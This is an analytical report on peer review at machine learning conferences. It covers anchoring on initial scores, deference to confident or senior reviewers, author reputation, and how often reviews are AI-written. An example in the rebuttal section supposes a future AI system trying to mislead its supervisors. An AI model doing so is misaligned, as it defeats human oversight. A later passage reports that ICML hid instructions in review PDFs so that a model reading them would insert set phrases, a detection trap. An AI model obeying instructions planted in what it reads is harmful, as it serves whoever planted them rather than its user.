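The paper's main result appeared in an animated graph. The 54 participants in the control group saw the whole animation, in which the paper's method improved a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other 54 saw only the first frame, in which the rating rose from 2.21 to 2.23, so the method looked almost useless.

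Everyone gave the paper an Overall score from 1 to 10 and five category scores from 1 to 4, including one called Evaluation for how well the evidence supported the conclusions. They also had to comment on any animated figures, or answer "N/A" if they had seen none. When participants in the second group answered "N/A", the experimenter acted surprised and said there should have been an animation. The experimenter had meanwhile replaced the page with the correct version. The participants refreshed it, watched the animation and could then revise their scores.

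By this point both groups had seen the same paper, so the second group's revised scores should be similar to the control group's unless anchoring kept them lower.

The team measured the difference with a statistic called A, the probability that a randomly chosen control participant gave a higher score than a randomly chosen participant from the frozen-figure group, counting a tie as half. For example, if two control participants gave a 6 and a 7 and two frozen-figure participants gave a 5 and a 6, the control score is higher in three of the four possible pairs and tied in the other, so A is 3.5/4, or 0.875. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher.

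| | Control group | Frozen figure, initial | Frozen figure, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Evaluation score (1–4) | 2.35 | 1.91 | 2.39 |
| A for Evaluation | | 0.64 (p = .0096) | 0.49 (p = .61) |
| Mean Overall score (1–10) | 6.04 | 5.52 | 5.91 |
| A for Overall | | 0.59 (p = .058) | 0.50 (p = .61) |

The frozen figure clearly lowered the initial Evaluation scores. It probably lowered the Overall scores too, but the evidence for that is weaker. After the correction, the two groups' scores were about the same, so the team found no significant evidence of anchoring.

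In the frozen-figure group, 15 of the 54 participants (28%) changed their Overall score, nine by one point and six by two. That 28% is close to the rate at ICLR in 2025. These changes were enough to bring the group roughly into line with the controls, so reviewers at a conference where three-quarters of scores never change could still be responding to new information about as much as they should.

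### How much anchoring the trial could have missed

The result is reassuring, but the comparison of Overall scores was too imprecise to rule out substantial anchoring. For the revised scores, the 95% confidence interval for A runs from 0.40 to 0.61. That interval includes 0.59, the value A would have kept if participants had ignored the correction completely. The revisions also closed only three-quarters of the original gap in mean Overall score.

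The Evaluation scores are more informative. Their interval ends at 0.59, below the initial difference of 0.64, so participants were probably not completely stuck on their first scores. But they could still have kept more than half of that difference. The team calculated the sample size from real conference data, but participants' scores varied more than expected. Some participants said they lacked the context to tell whether even the larger improvement mattered, which would have weakened the effect of the frozen figure.

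The team had planned to compare only the mean Overall scores. It added the Evaluation scores, and it switched from means to A because the points on a rating scale may not be evenly spaced. Both changes are sensible, and the planned comparison also shows little difference (5.91 against 6.04).

The technical error was a clever choice because it was nobody's fault. In a real review, a reviewer may accept that she misunderstood a section and still take off a point because it was badly written. Her score would barely move, but she would be penalising a real fault in the paper, not anchoring on her first score. With a broken web page, participants had no reason to blame the authors. They also had no careless reading of their own to admit, so the trial could not measure how much pride stops reviewers from changing their scores.

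The correction also came from an experimenter with no stake in the score. Authors want their papers accepted, so reviewers have reason to discount what they promise or assert. A reviewer who changes a score only halfway after a rebuttal may be treating the rebuttal as advocacy, whereas participants in the trial could see the missing data for themselves.

Finally, participants revised their scores within minutes, when someone on the call asked them to, and no other reviewer was watching. At ICML in 2026, by contrast, the rebuttal period began 12 days after reviews were due, each reviewer had several other papers to deal with, and her colleagues could see whether she changed her score. Liu and colleagues suggest that reviewers might defend their first position to protect their image, but they deliberately left this pressure out of their study. The medical grant trials showed that colleagues'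 scores can also pull a reviewer away from her first score, so the net effect of adding other reviewers is hard to predict.

Because of these limits, the trial can't reliably show how often conference reviewers are anchored. But it is the most direct test of whether committing to a score makes reviewers ignore corrections, and it found no sign of that. The trial gives conferences no reason to stop collecting initial scores.

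### Rebuttals that dispute a conceptual objection

The trial tested how reviewers respond to a corrected figure, so applying its result to a dispute over concepts is an inference. Suppose a paper shows that non-experts can supervise a current language model on difficult questions. A reviewer gives it a 3, objecting that this is weak evidence about a future system that is trying to mislead its supervisors. The authors reply that their method never relies on the system's honesty. They have no new data to show her, so she has to decide whether their argument works.

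Anchoring could well be stronger here than in the trial. The reviewer's first opinion can influence how convincing she finds the reply, while a graph that rises to 2.63 leaves much less room for interpretation. But she may be right to keep her 3, because the authors' argument may be bad. An area chair can't tell from the unchanged score which has happened, but could ask her which step of the reply she rejects.

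The ICLR records offer a little evidence. Kargaran and colleagues found that clarifications backed by evidence were associated with higher scores, and vague defences with unchanged ones. Open disagreement with the reviewer also tended to be associated with unchanged scores, but that estimate varied widely between runs of their model. If the pattern is real, conceptual papers are at a disadvantage, since their authors often have only an argument to offer. But objections about evidence may be easier to answer, because authors can supply the evidence, so the pattern doesn't show that reviewers are stubborn about concepts.

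Researchers could test this by adapting the frozen-figure design. One group would review a version of the alignment paper that answers the objection. The other would review a version without the answer, submit scores, then read the same answer and revise their scores. If the second group's revised scores were lower than the first group's, that would suggest anchoring, even though nobody knows the paper's correct score. To keep reviewers from penalising the authors for leaving the answer out, the researchers could put it in an appendix and tell reviewers that the website had failed to load it.

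## Deference to confident and senior reviewers

A reviewer who is willing to change her first score has to decide whose opinion to move towards. She may be tempted to follow colleagues who sound certain, or whom she knows to be senior. Following them makes the panel more accurate if such colleagues tend to have better judgement, and less accurate if they don't.

### How much weight a better judge deserves

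Suppose two reviewers score a paper, and their errors are independent and average zero. The first reviewer's error variance is a and the second's is b. If an area chair gives the first score a share w of the weight and the second score the rest, the error variance of the combined score is:

w²a + (1 − w)²b

This is smallest when w = b/(a + b), which weights each reviewer in proportion to her precision, the statistical term for one over her error variance. A reviewer whose errors are typically half as large as a colleague's has a quarter of the variance, so she should get four times the weight.

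Suppose a confident reviewer gives a paper a 2 and a hesitant one gives it a 5. The plain average is 3.5, but if the confident reviewer gets four times the weight, the combined score is 2.6. If her confidence reflects greater accuracy, with an error variance of 1 against her colleague's 4, the combined score has an error variance of 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4, or 0.8. If both reviewers have an error variance of 4, the combined score's error variance is 0.8² × 4 + 0.2² × 4, or 2.72.

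| Error variances (confident, hesitant) | Plain average | Four times the weight on the confident reviewer | Confident reviewer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence earned (1, 4) | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Equally accurate (4, 4) | 2.00 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| Confident reviewer less accurate (4, 1) | 1.25 | 2.60 | 4.00 |

Compared with a plain average, giving the confident reviewer four times the weight cuts the error variance by 36% when the confidence is earned and raises it by 36% when the reviewers are equally accurate. When they are equally accurate, the two reviews carry only as much information as 1.5 equally weighted ones. If the confident reviewer is less accurate, the error variance more than doubles. An area chair who thinks the first two cases are equally likely should give the confident reviewer only 1.6 times the weight.

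The rule changes if the reviewers' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 and variances of 1 and 4, the best weight for the less accurate reviewer is zero.

### When confidence is a good guide

People tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit called the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the stocks he gave a 70% chance did rise. The other was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in two the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed.

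Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. Researchers may be more reflective than average, so a reviewer who claims to be absolutely certain about an open question could lose credibility with colleagues.

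Sharing confidence can also make a group more accurate. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person answered alone, and pairs who disagreed talked until they settled on an answer. When both members were about equally good at the task, the pair did better than its better member. This held even when they weren't told which answers were right, but not when they could exchange only their answers.

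The researchers then secretly added visual noise to one partner's display. These pairs did no better than the partner with the clearer view, and most did worse when the gap in ability was very large.

The results fitted a model in which people communicate only how confident they are. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each person is to small differences in contrast, the pair's sensitivity in this model is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. This is higher than the better member's sensitivity only if the other member is more than √2 − 1 times (about 41%) as sensitive. If the pair instead weighted each person's estimate by its precision, their sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is always higher than the better member's.

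Confidence sharing in effect weights people by one over the standard deviation of their errors, when it should weight them by one over the variance. In the reviewing example, the more accurate reviewer would get twice the weight of the other when she should get four times as much. So even if a specialist and a newcomer report their confidence honestly, the newcomer may get too much weight.

### When the confident answer is the popular mistake

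Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, showed that pairs can have this benefit without talking to each other. He gave the same kind of visual task to 38 people who worked alone, matched them into pairs afterwards, and took the more confident member's answer each time. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair.

He then analysed judgements about the lengths of lines and the areas of shapes, including many that most people got wrong. Where most people were right, the more confident answer was correct 86% of the time, compared with 82% for the better member. Where most people were wrong, the more confident answer was correct 20% of the time, compared with 27% for the better member and 32% for the less confident answer.

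Koriat argues that people draw considerations from a pool they largely share with everyone else, and feel confident when these agree. Confidence therefore tracks how popular an answer is, even when nobody knows what others have said, and it tracks the truth only when the popular answer is true. For example, when two people disagree about whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong. Koriat (2018) reported the same reversal across 16 experiments in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*.

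The same thing could happen in peer review when a field shares a mistaken assumption, although these questions had two possible answers and a paper's merit is more complicated. Suppose most reviewers wrongly believe that a method for supervising today's models will also work on far more capable ones. The reviewers who are surest of this may be the worst judges of a paper on that method, and alignment researchers seldom get the quick feedback that would correct misplaced confidence.

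### People usually follow advice too little

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. People also judged an adviser's reliability quickly, and how they revised those judgements suggests that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. The literature review *Social information use and social information waste* (2021) found at least 45 studies in which participants gave too little weight to information from others.

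People typically move 20–30% of the way towards an adviser's answer. If the adviser is as accurate as they are, they should move halfway. In many experiments the adviser is an expert, and *Context of advice* explains that people should then move more than halfway.

This is consistent with the confidence heuristic, because people can follow confident advisers more than hesitant ones and still follow both too little. It also limits the harm that misplaced confidence can do. Suppose a hesitant reviewer moves her score a quarter of the way towards her confident colleague's, the colleague doesn't move, and the area chair averages their final scores. If the two reviewers are equally accurate, the error variance of the average is only 6% higher than if neither had moved. If the confident reviewer is four times as precise, the variance is 24% lower.

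If the hesitant reviewer instead adopts her colleague's score completely, the error variance doubles in the first case and falls by 20% in the second. Slight deference is therefore a good policy even when confidence is only sometimes justified, but complete deference is a poor one. Reviewers in the medical grant trials mostly moved their scores by a single point, which is closer to slight deference.

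### Confidence scores at conferences

Machine learning conferences ask reviewers to rate their confidence, but a single rating combines several things. On the 2021 NeurIPS form, which Beygelzimer and colleagues reproduce, a 5 meant that the reviewer was absolutely certain, knew the related work very well and had checked the details carefully. No rating accurately described a reviewer who knew the literature but had not checked the proof.

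Confidence scales also differ between conferences. According to *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a confidence score of 1 meant an educated guess at the robotics conference CoRL in 2023, but at ICLR in 2024 it meant that the reviewer could not assess the paper and had asked the area chair to find another reviewer.

Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025), in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, compared reviewers' confidence scores with the text of about 34,000 reviews, mostly from ICLR between 2017 and 2022. Reviews with a confidence score of 1 averaged 239 words, and those with a 5 averaged 511. The least confident reviewers expressed more doubts about clarity than about soundness, and the most confident did the reverse. This pattern is consistent with confident reviewers understanding the papers better.

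Wu and colleagues conclude that reviewers' confidence ratings are reliable, but they tested only whether the ratings fit the text of the reviews, not whether the reviewers were right. The fit is also weak in places. Confident reviewers wrote more sentences expressing uncertainty, which the team attributes partly to their reviews being longer. Dividing the average number of these sentences by the average total number of sentences gives roughly 14–19% at every confidence level, with no steady decline as confidence rises. A colleague reading a review may therefore be unable to tell from its hedging how sure the reviewer was.

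Each extra point of reviewer confidence was also associated with about 11% lower odds of acceptance, after adjusting for which aspects of the paper the reviewer discussed. Wu and colleagues suggest that confident reviewers have stricter standards. It may instead be easier to be certain of a flaw than of a merit, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof. The analysis did not separate confident praise from confident criticism, so it does not show whether area chairs gave confident reviewers more weight.

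At NeurIPS 2014, area chairs used confidence ratings to decide how much weight to give a review and whether to seek another one. NeurIPS now warns its chairs that the ratings may reflect personality. However, Cortes and Lawrence found that the average confidence of one committee correlated at 0.39 with that of a second, independent committee judging the same papers. The committees had different members, so the reviewers' personalities can't explain the correlation, but the clarity of the papers could.

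Two reviewers of the same paper read the same prose, so any difference in their confidence must come from something else, such as expertise, care or temperament. An area chair could partly correct for temperament by checking whether a reviewer rates their confidence 5 on every paper. Koriat similarly rescaled people's confidence ratings so that nobody counted as more confident overall. Area chairs should also use the ratings reviewers gave before discussion, because in experiments with pairs, partners' confidence tends to converge over repeated decisions (*How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, 2026).

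Neither of these studies shows whether confident reviewers are right more often or agree more with qualified outsiders. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment could help answer the second question, because each paper had two separate committees. If confidence reflects precision, scores from reviewers who rated their confidence at 5 should be closer to the other committee's average than scores from reviewers who rated theirs at 3. Beygelzimer and colleagues did not break their results down by confidence in this way.

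### Hiding reviewers' names from each other

Conferences can also influence deference by deciding whether reviewers see each other's names. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested this at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which received 701 submissions. The researchers randomly divided both papers and reviewers into two groups and matched reviewers only with papers in their own group. Reviewers could see who else was reviewing the paper in one group but not in the other.

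Authors and reviewers were anonymous to each other throughout. The same area chairs handled both groups and always knew who the reviewers were. Reviewers could opt out and knew that the conference was comparing forms of anonymity, but they did not know what the team would measure. The team counted professors and professional researchers as senior, and students and postdoctoral researchers as junior.

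| | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, excluding withdrawals | 322 | 310 |
| Reviewers | 289 | 289 |
| Acceptance rate | 36% | 37% |
| Posts per reviewer per paper | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Posts by senior reviewers | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Posts by junior reviewers | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Decision closest to senior reviewers only | 40% | 50% |
| Decision closest to junior reviewers only | 29% | 25% |
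| Mean politeness of posts (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.71 |

Reviewers wrote slightly more when names were hidden, though the difference was of borderline significance (p = .051). Nearly all of it came from senior reviewers, who posted less when others could see their names. Junior reviewers posted about equally often in both groups, so there was little sign that they held back in front of well-known colleagues.

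To measure influence, the team took the 242 papers in each group that had at least one senior and one junior reviewer. For each paper, they identified the reviewer whose initial score was closest to the decision, which meant the highest score for an accepted paper and the lowest for a rejected one. When names were visible, this was a senior reviewer in 50% of cases and a junior one in 25%, with ties between the two in the rest. When names were hidden, the shares were 40% and 29%. The shift towards senior reviewers was statistically significant (p = .04).

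The area chairs knew the reviewers' rank in both groups, so that knowledge alone can't explain the shift. Senior reviewers posted less, so they didn't gain influence by posting more. The most likely explanation is that other reviewers gave senior reviewers' opinions more weight, though the trial did not track who changed their mind in response to whom. Senior reviewers may also have been less willing to change their minds when others knew who they were, although highly cited reviewers in the medical grant trial resisted changing theirs even when they were anonymous.

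The evidence for the shift is moderate, because a p-value of .04 is not far below the usual threshold and the team examined several outcomes. Senior reviewers also happened to write 63% of the reviews in the group with visible names, compared with 60% in the other group. That difference would make decisions agree with a senior reviewer slightly more often by chance, but it probably explains only a small part of the shift.

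Rastogi and colleagues call the extra influence "undue", but the trial didn't measure whether decisions got better or worse. If senior reviewers are more precise, giving their views some extra weight would help. A professor who has worked on a problem for ten years may deserve extra weight on that problem but not on a neighbouring one, and seeing the professor's name could help other reviewers tell which case applies. A measure that puts all professors and industry researchers in one category can't show whether reviewers deferred to relevant expertise or just to rank.

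Program chairs have worried that anonymity makes reviewers rude. The team had a language model rate the politeness of all 1,125 posts and found no significant difference between the two groups (p = .72). The ratings were noisy, and two ratings of the same post had a correlation of only 0.42. Reviewers in both groups also knew that the area chair could see their names, which may have kept them polite.

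The team also surveyed the reviewers, about a fifth of whom responded. Reviewers in the two groups reported similar experiences. Those whose names were visible felt slightly more comfortable expressing their opinions (4.10 against 3.85 on a five-point scale), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The 159 reviewers and area chairs who were asked which policy they preferred leaned slightly towards hiding names, with an average of 0.35 on a scale from −2 to 2. They ranked feeling safe to express an opinion as the most important consideration and politeness as the least important.

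Twelve of 167 respondents (7%) reported experiencing dishonest behaviour that happened because reviewers could see each other's names, nearly always at other conferences. Some described reviewers who revealed their colleagues' identities to the authors. Two had seen renowned researchers use their stature to sway a discussion. Hiding names does not fully prevent this, since some respondents said that well-known researchers had identified themselves in anonymous discussions.

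On balance, the trial supports hiding reviewers' names from each other. This did not reduce discussion or make it measurably less polite, and it probably reduced deference to rank. ICML already hides names, but the policy may have less effect in a field as small as alignment, where reviewers may recognise each other anyway.

### What these studies leave untested about assertive tone

An anonymous reviewer can still sound authoritative. "This result is trivial" may sway other reviewers more than "I think this follows from earlier work", although the second gives them something to check. The UAI trial did not test this, because the team varied whether names were visible, not how reviewers wrote. Wu and colleagues compared the wording of reviews with the reviewers' own confidence ratings, but did not measure the effect on other reviewers. The students in Price and Stone's experiments responded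 to numerical forecasts from fictional advisers, which are a poor substitute for a technical argument about a paper.

To test the effect of tone directly, researchers could write an assertive and a tentative version of the same objection and randomly show reviewers one of them before they revise their scores. They would need to do this with both correct and mistaken objections. If the assertive version moved reviewers equally far in both cases, tone would be swaying them regardless of whether the objection was right. For an alignment paper, the researchers could plant an error in a proof or an experiment, so that they would know which objections were correct even if nobody could say whether the paper's larger claim was true.

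## Author reputation, earlier verdicts and AI-written reviews

Collecting initial scores separately stops reviewers from copying each other, but they can still make the same mistake if they all see the same information before they write. Suppose a paper deserves a 4, and each of its four reviewers adds half a point because they know it comes from a famous laboratory. Their average is half a point too high, and adding a fifth reviewer who also knew where the paper came from wouldn't lower it. Over many papers, signals like this raise the correlation between reviewers' errors and so lower the effective number of reviewers, even if nobody herds.

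The laboratory's name may still be useful evidence. If its past papers have usually been sound, a reviewer could reasonably score the next one slightly higher. But that bonus should shrink as more people read the paper itself, and averaging four scores that all include the same bonus does not reduce it.

### Famous authors and institutions

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested the effect of authors' names at a conference on web search and data mining. Nearly all of the 500 papers had four reviewers, two from a pool that could see the authors' names and institutions and two from a pool that could not. The experiment ended before the discussion phase.

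The team measured each paper's quality by the scores from reviewers who couldn't see the names. They then checked whether a well-known name made the other reviewers more likely to recommend acceptance than that quality would predict.

| Source of the paper | Papers | Odds of a positive review multiplied by | Equivalent improvement in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous author | 81 | 1.63 | 0.61 |
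| A top-50 university | 135 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 0.92 |

Multiplying the odds by 2.10 would raise a 25% chance of a positive review to 41%. Reviewers who saw authors' names did not give higher scores overall, so the names seem to have helped some papers and hurt others.

These estimates are probably too high. Quality was measured from only two reviews per paper, and the correlation between two reviews was just 0.38. If famous authors write better papers than two noisy reviews can reveal, their names will seem to help even when reviewers ignore them. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh raised this objection in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019). Reviewers also saw the names when they bid for papers, and Tomkins and colleagues caution that the two groups of reviewers may have chosen papers for different reasons.

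In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of measuring quality by using a single finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. Of those who agreed, 23% recommended rejection when they saw only the laureate's name, 48% when they saw no name, and 65% when they saw only the junior author's.

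At these rates, three reviewers who never communicate would all recommend rejection 27% of the time if they saw the junior author's name, but only about 1% of the time if they saw the laureate's. An area chair could easily take a unanimous rejection in the first case for strong evidence about the paper.

A Nobel prize is an extreme case, and older experiments, several of which Tomkins and colleagues summarise, give a less uniform picture. Okike and colleagues sent reviewers for an orthopaedics journal an invented paper credited to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Reviewers who saw those names were significantly more favourable. But when Blank randomly assigned 1,498 economics papers to review with or without names, hiding the names made little difference to authors at the top and bottom institutions. Those in the middle did better when reviewers could see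 who they were.

In the best-known study, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers under invented names to the journals that had published them. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine. However, the study had no comparison group with the original names. Two NeurIPS committees often disagree about the same paper, so some of the eight might have been rejected even under their original names.

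### Preprints and laboratory publicity

Machine learning conferences hide authors' names, so reputation can affect a review only if the reviewer finds out who wrote the paper. In *To ArXiv or Not to ArXiv*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at ICML 2021 and at a smaller conference on economics and computation. More than a third admitted to searching online for a paper they were reviewing. About 11% of the ICML researchers asked about a preprint from a top-ten institution had seen it outside the review process, compared with 7% for other preprints.

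It is less clear that preprints help famous authors. In *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, Elazar and colleagues (2023) compared ICLR papers from 2018 to 2022 that were posted online before review with those that were not, adjusting for topic, authors and an indirect measure of quality. Posting early had at most a small effect on acceptance, and the effect was not significantly larger for highly cited authors or highly ranked institutions. Authors chose whether to post early, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but ICLR is the kind of conference that reviews alignment research.

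AI companies often announce their alignment research on their own websites, sometimes before a conference has reviewed it. No study has measured how this affects the reviews. The large multiplier for companies at the 2017 conference may not apply here, because those reviewers saw the company's name on the review form and were judging work on web search. Some reviewers of an alignment paper may trust a company because it has privileged access to its own models, while others may suspect it of trying to make its products look safe. If both kinds review the same paper, the company's name could make their scores diverge.

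Publicity affects reviewers' independence more once most of a panel has seen it. If each reviewer has an 11% chance of recognising a paper, the chance that at least two out of four recognise it is only about 6%. If a widely shared announcement raises each reviewer's chance to 60%, the chance that at least two recognise it rises to 82%. An announcement also explains why the authors consider the result important, so several reviewers may share an interpretation of an experiment before they read the paper.

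### Knowing that another conference rejected the paper

An earlier verdict can also influence a whole panel of reviewers. For *Prior and Prejudice* (2021), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues recruited 133 master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates to review 19 papers. They told some reviewers, chosen at random, that their paper was a resubmission that a similar conference had rejected. These reviewers gave overall scores 0.78 points lower than the others on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.30). Of the specific criteria, they marked quality down the most.

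Some penalty for an earlier rejection is reasonable. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment suggests that one committee's rejection is modest evidence against a paper, and it is out of date if the authors have since fixed the problem. If all four reviewers know of the rejection and each takes off 0.78 points, the average falls by the same amount. A second rejection would then partly repeat the first, although it would look like the opinion of a new panel.

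The participants were novices, so the penalty may be smaller among experienced reviewers. But conferences rely heavily on student reviewers, and anyone who searches for a paper that ICLR rejected can find its old reviews.

### How common AI-written reviews are

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a newer source of shared influence on reviewers. If four reviewers each privately ask the same model what is wrong with a paper, they may get much the same answer.

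| Conference | What researchers estimated | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Written with AI assistance (a minimum) | 15.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | More than 15% AI-generated text | 27% |
| ICLR 2026 | AI-generated | 21% |
| ICML 2026, reviewers assigned to a ban on AI | Partly or wholly AI-generated | 52% |
| ICML 2026, reviewers allowed limited AI use | Partly or wholly AI-generated | 65% |

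*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) gives the 2024 estimate. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) report the 2025 figure in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* and found that the share had almost doubled in a year. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report the figure for ICLR 2026, which covers 15,899 reviews, in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. The ICML figures come from Dudík and colleagues, who ran a sample of reviews through a commercial detector.

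The rows count different things, so they don't form a trend. Detectors also often mistake a human review for an AI-written one if the reviewer used a model to polish the prose. Dudík and colleagues surveyed reviewers after the review process ended and found that polishing was the most common use, reported by 74% of those who had used a model. A reviewer who writes her own criticisms and asks a model to correct the grammar is still giving an independent opinion.

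The same survey found other uses that are more relevant to independence. Among reviewers allowed limited use of LLMs, 41% had a model check technical correctness, which the rules did not address. Another 15% had it identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses, which the rules prohibited. Reviewers often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. One admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment."

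Conferences and journals have widely different rules on reviewers' use of AI. The computer vision conferences CVPR and ECCV banned reviewers from using language models in 2026. *Nature* allows help with language only, while ACL Rolling Review also permits tools that help check proofs. ICLR 2026 did not prohibit any particular use but required reviewers to disclose any use. NeurIPS forbids reviewers from sharing information about submissions with models it has not approved.

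Bans on using models in peer review are hard to enforce. ICML put hidden instructions in the PDFs it gave to reviewers under its ban, so that a model reading the file would insert two chosen phrases into its review. This caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 submissions as a result. In the anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway.

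### What the trials of AI assistance measured

ICML 2026 randomly assigned some willing reviewers to a policy that banned AI use or to one that allowed limited use. Dudík and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. The average scores differed by 0.002 points on the six-point scale, with a confidence interval of −0.067 to 0.071. In a separate comparison of papers randomly assigned to one policy, acceptance rates were 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under limited use.

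This is strong evidence that the choice of policy barely affects average scores, but weaker evidence about AI-written reviews. The policies changed the share of wholly human-written reviews by only about 13 percentage points. Dividing the top of the interval by 0.13 gives about half a point, so letting a model write the review could raise the score a reviewer gives by that much. The survey suggests that the policies changed how often reviewers used a model at all by about 69 percentage points, so the limit for any model use is closer to a tenth of a point.

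A near-zero average also doesn't show that reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose a model leads all its users to overrate half of the papers by a point and underrate the other half by a point. Their average score stays the same, but they share an error on every paper. Shared errors don't cancel within a panel, so stronger ones should make papers' mean scores more spread out. At ICML, the spread was no wider under limited use, where the standard deviation of papers' mean scores was 0.72, than under the ban, where it was 0.74. But models that avoid extreme scores would reduce the spread, which could hide the effect of shared errors.

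*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an observational analysis that suggests a different average effect. At ICLR 2024, papers that received an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers that didn't, and the difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers. However, the AI assistance was not randomly assigned, and reviewers who use models may differ from those who don't in other ways.

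ICLR 2025 tested a more limited kind of help, a system that read a reviewer's draft and privately suggested improvements. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who built it, describe the test in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). The system suggested making vague criticisms specific, pointed out passages that might answer the reviewer's questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. The team randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for this feedback.

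Reviewers updated 27% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9% in the control group. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, though the team had picked only cases where the reviewer adopted most of the suggestions. The feedback had no significant effect on average score changes before the rebuttal or on acceptance rates.

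The system never saw the reviewer's scores, and its designers told it to work on the reviewer's existing ideas without adding new ones. A reviewer who disliked a theorem's assumptions might explain that objection better, while her colleague still worried about the experiments. This design should preserve most of the differences between reviewers, although the team did not report whether reviewers' scores became more alike.

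AAAI, another large AI conference, went further in its 2026 round by giving each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Producing them all took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

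Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. People are poor judges of what influenced them, so the true share could be higher. Every paper had an AI review, so there was no comparison group to check this against.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Baumann and colleagues generated AI reviews of 60 ICLR papers and measured how similar the texts were on a scale where 1 means identical in content and style. Human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.81, and AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88. AI reviews were also more alike across different papers. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in the human reviews of even 1% of papers. In reviews that people actually submitted to ICLR 2026, the difference in similarity across papers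 was much smaller, with AI-generated reviews at 0.49 and the rest at 0.47.

Similar verdicts matter more than similar wording. The correlation between two AI reviewers' scores was 0.49, but between AI and human scores it was only 0.15. This suggests that the models share some standard or error that people don't, though sixty papers are too few to be confident of this. If AI reviewers agreed only because they were better at recognising merit, and everyone's errors were independent, the expected correlation between an AI and a human score would be √(0.49 × 0.15), or 0.27. The 0.15 in this calculation is the correlation between two human reviewers' initial scores at ICLR 2025.

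Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than the scores in AI-generated reviews. That is weak evidence that the human scores were more accurate, because people wrote most of the reviews the area chairs read.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, provide clearer evidence of shared mistakes. They extracted 1,099 research proposals from ICLR papers, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They took the correct answers from papers whose reviewers had largely agreed about soundness. With ordinary instructions, the models approved an average of 74% of the unsound proposals.

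Meta's Llama 3.3 approved 98.0% of the unsound proposals and OpenAI's GPT-4o approved 94.5%, so the two models, though built by different companies, made the same mistake on at least 92.5% of them. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrongly approved 35%, and newer models may do better still. The original reviewers had also seen the results, which the models had not. But when 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same limited information as the models, the models still approved an average of 65% of those the researchers considered unsound.

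When Ho and colleagues told the models to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of the unsound proposals. They also recognised only 36% of the sound ones, down from 92%, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. A conference that gave all its reviewers the same AI tool could therefore make every panel harsher or more lenient by changing a few lines of instructions.

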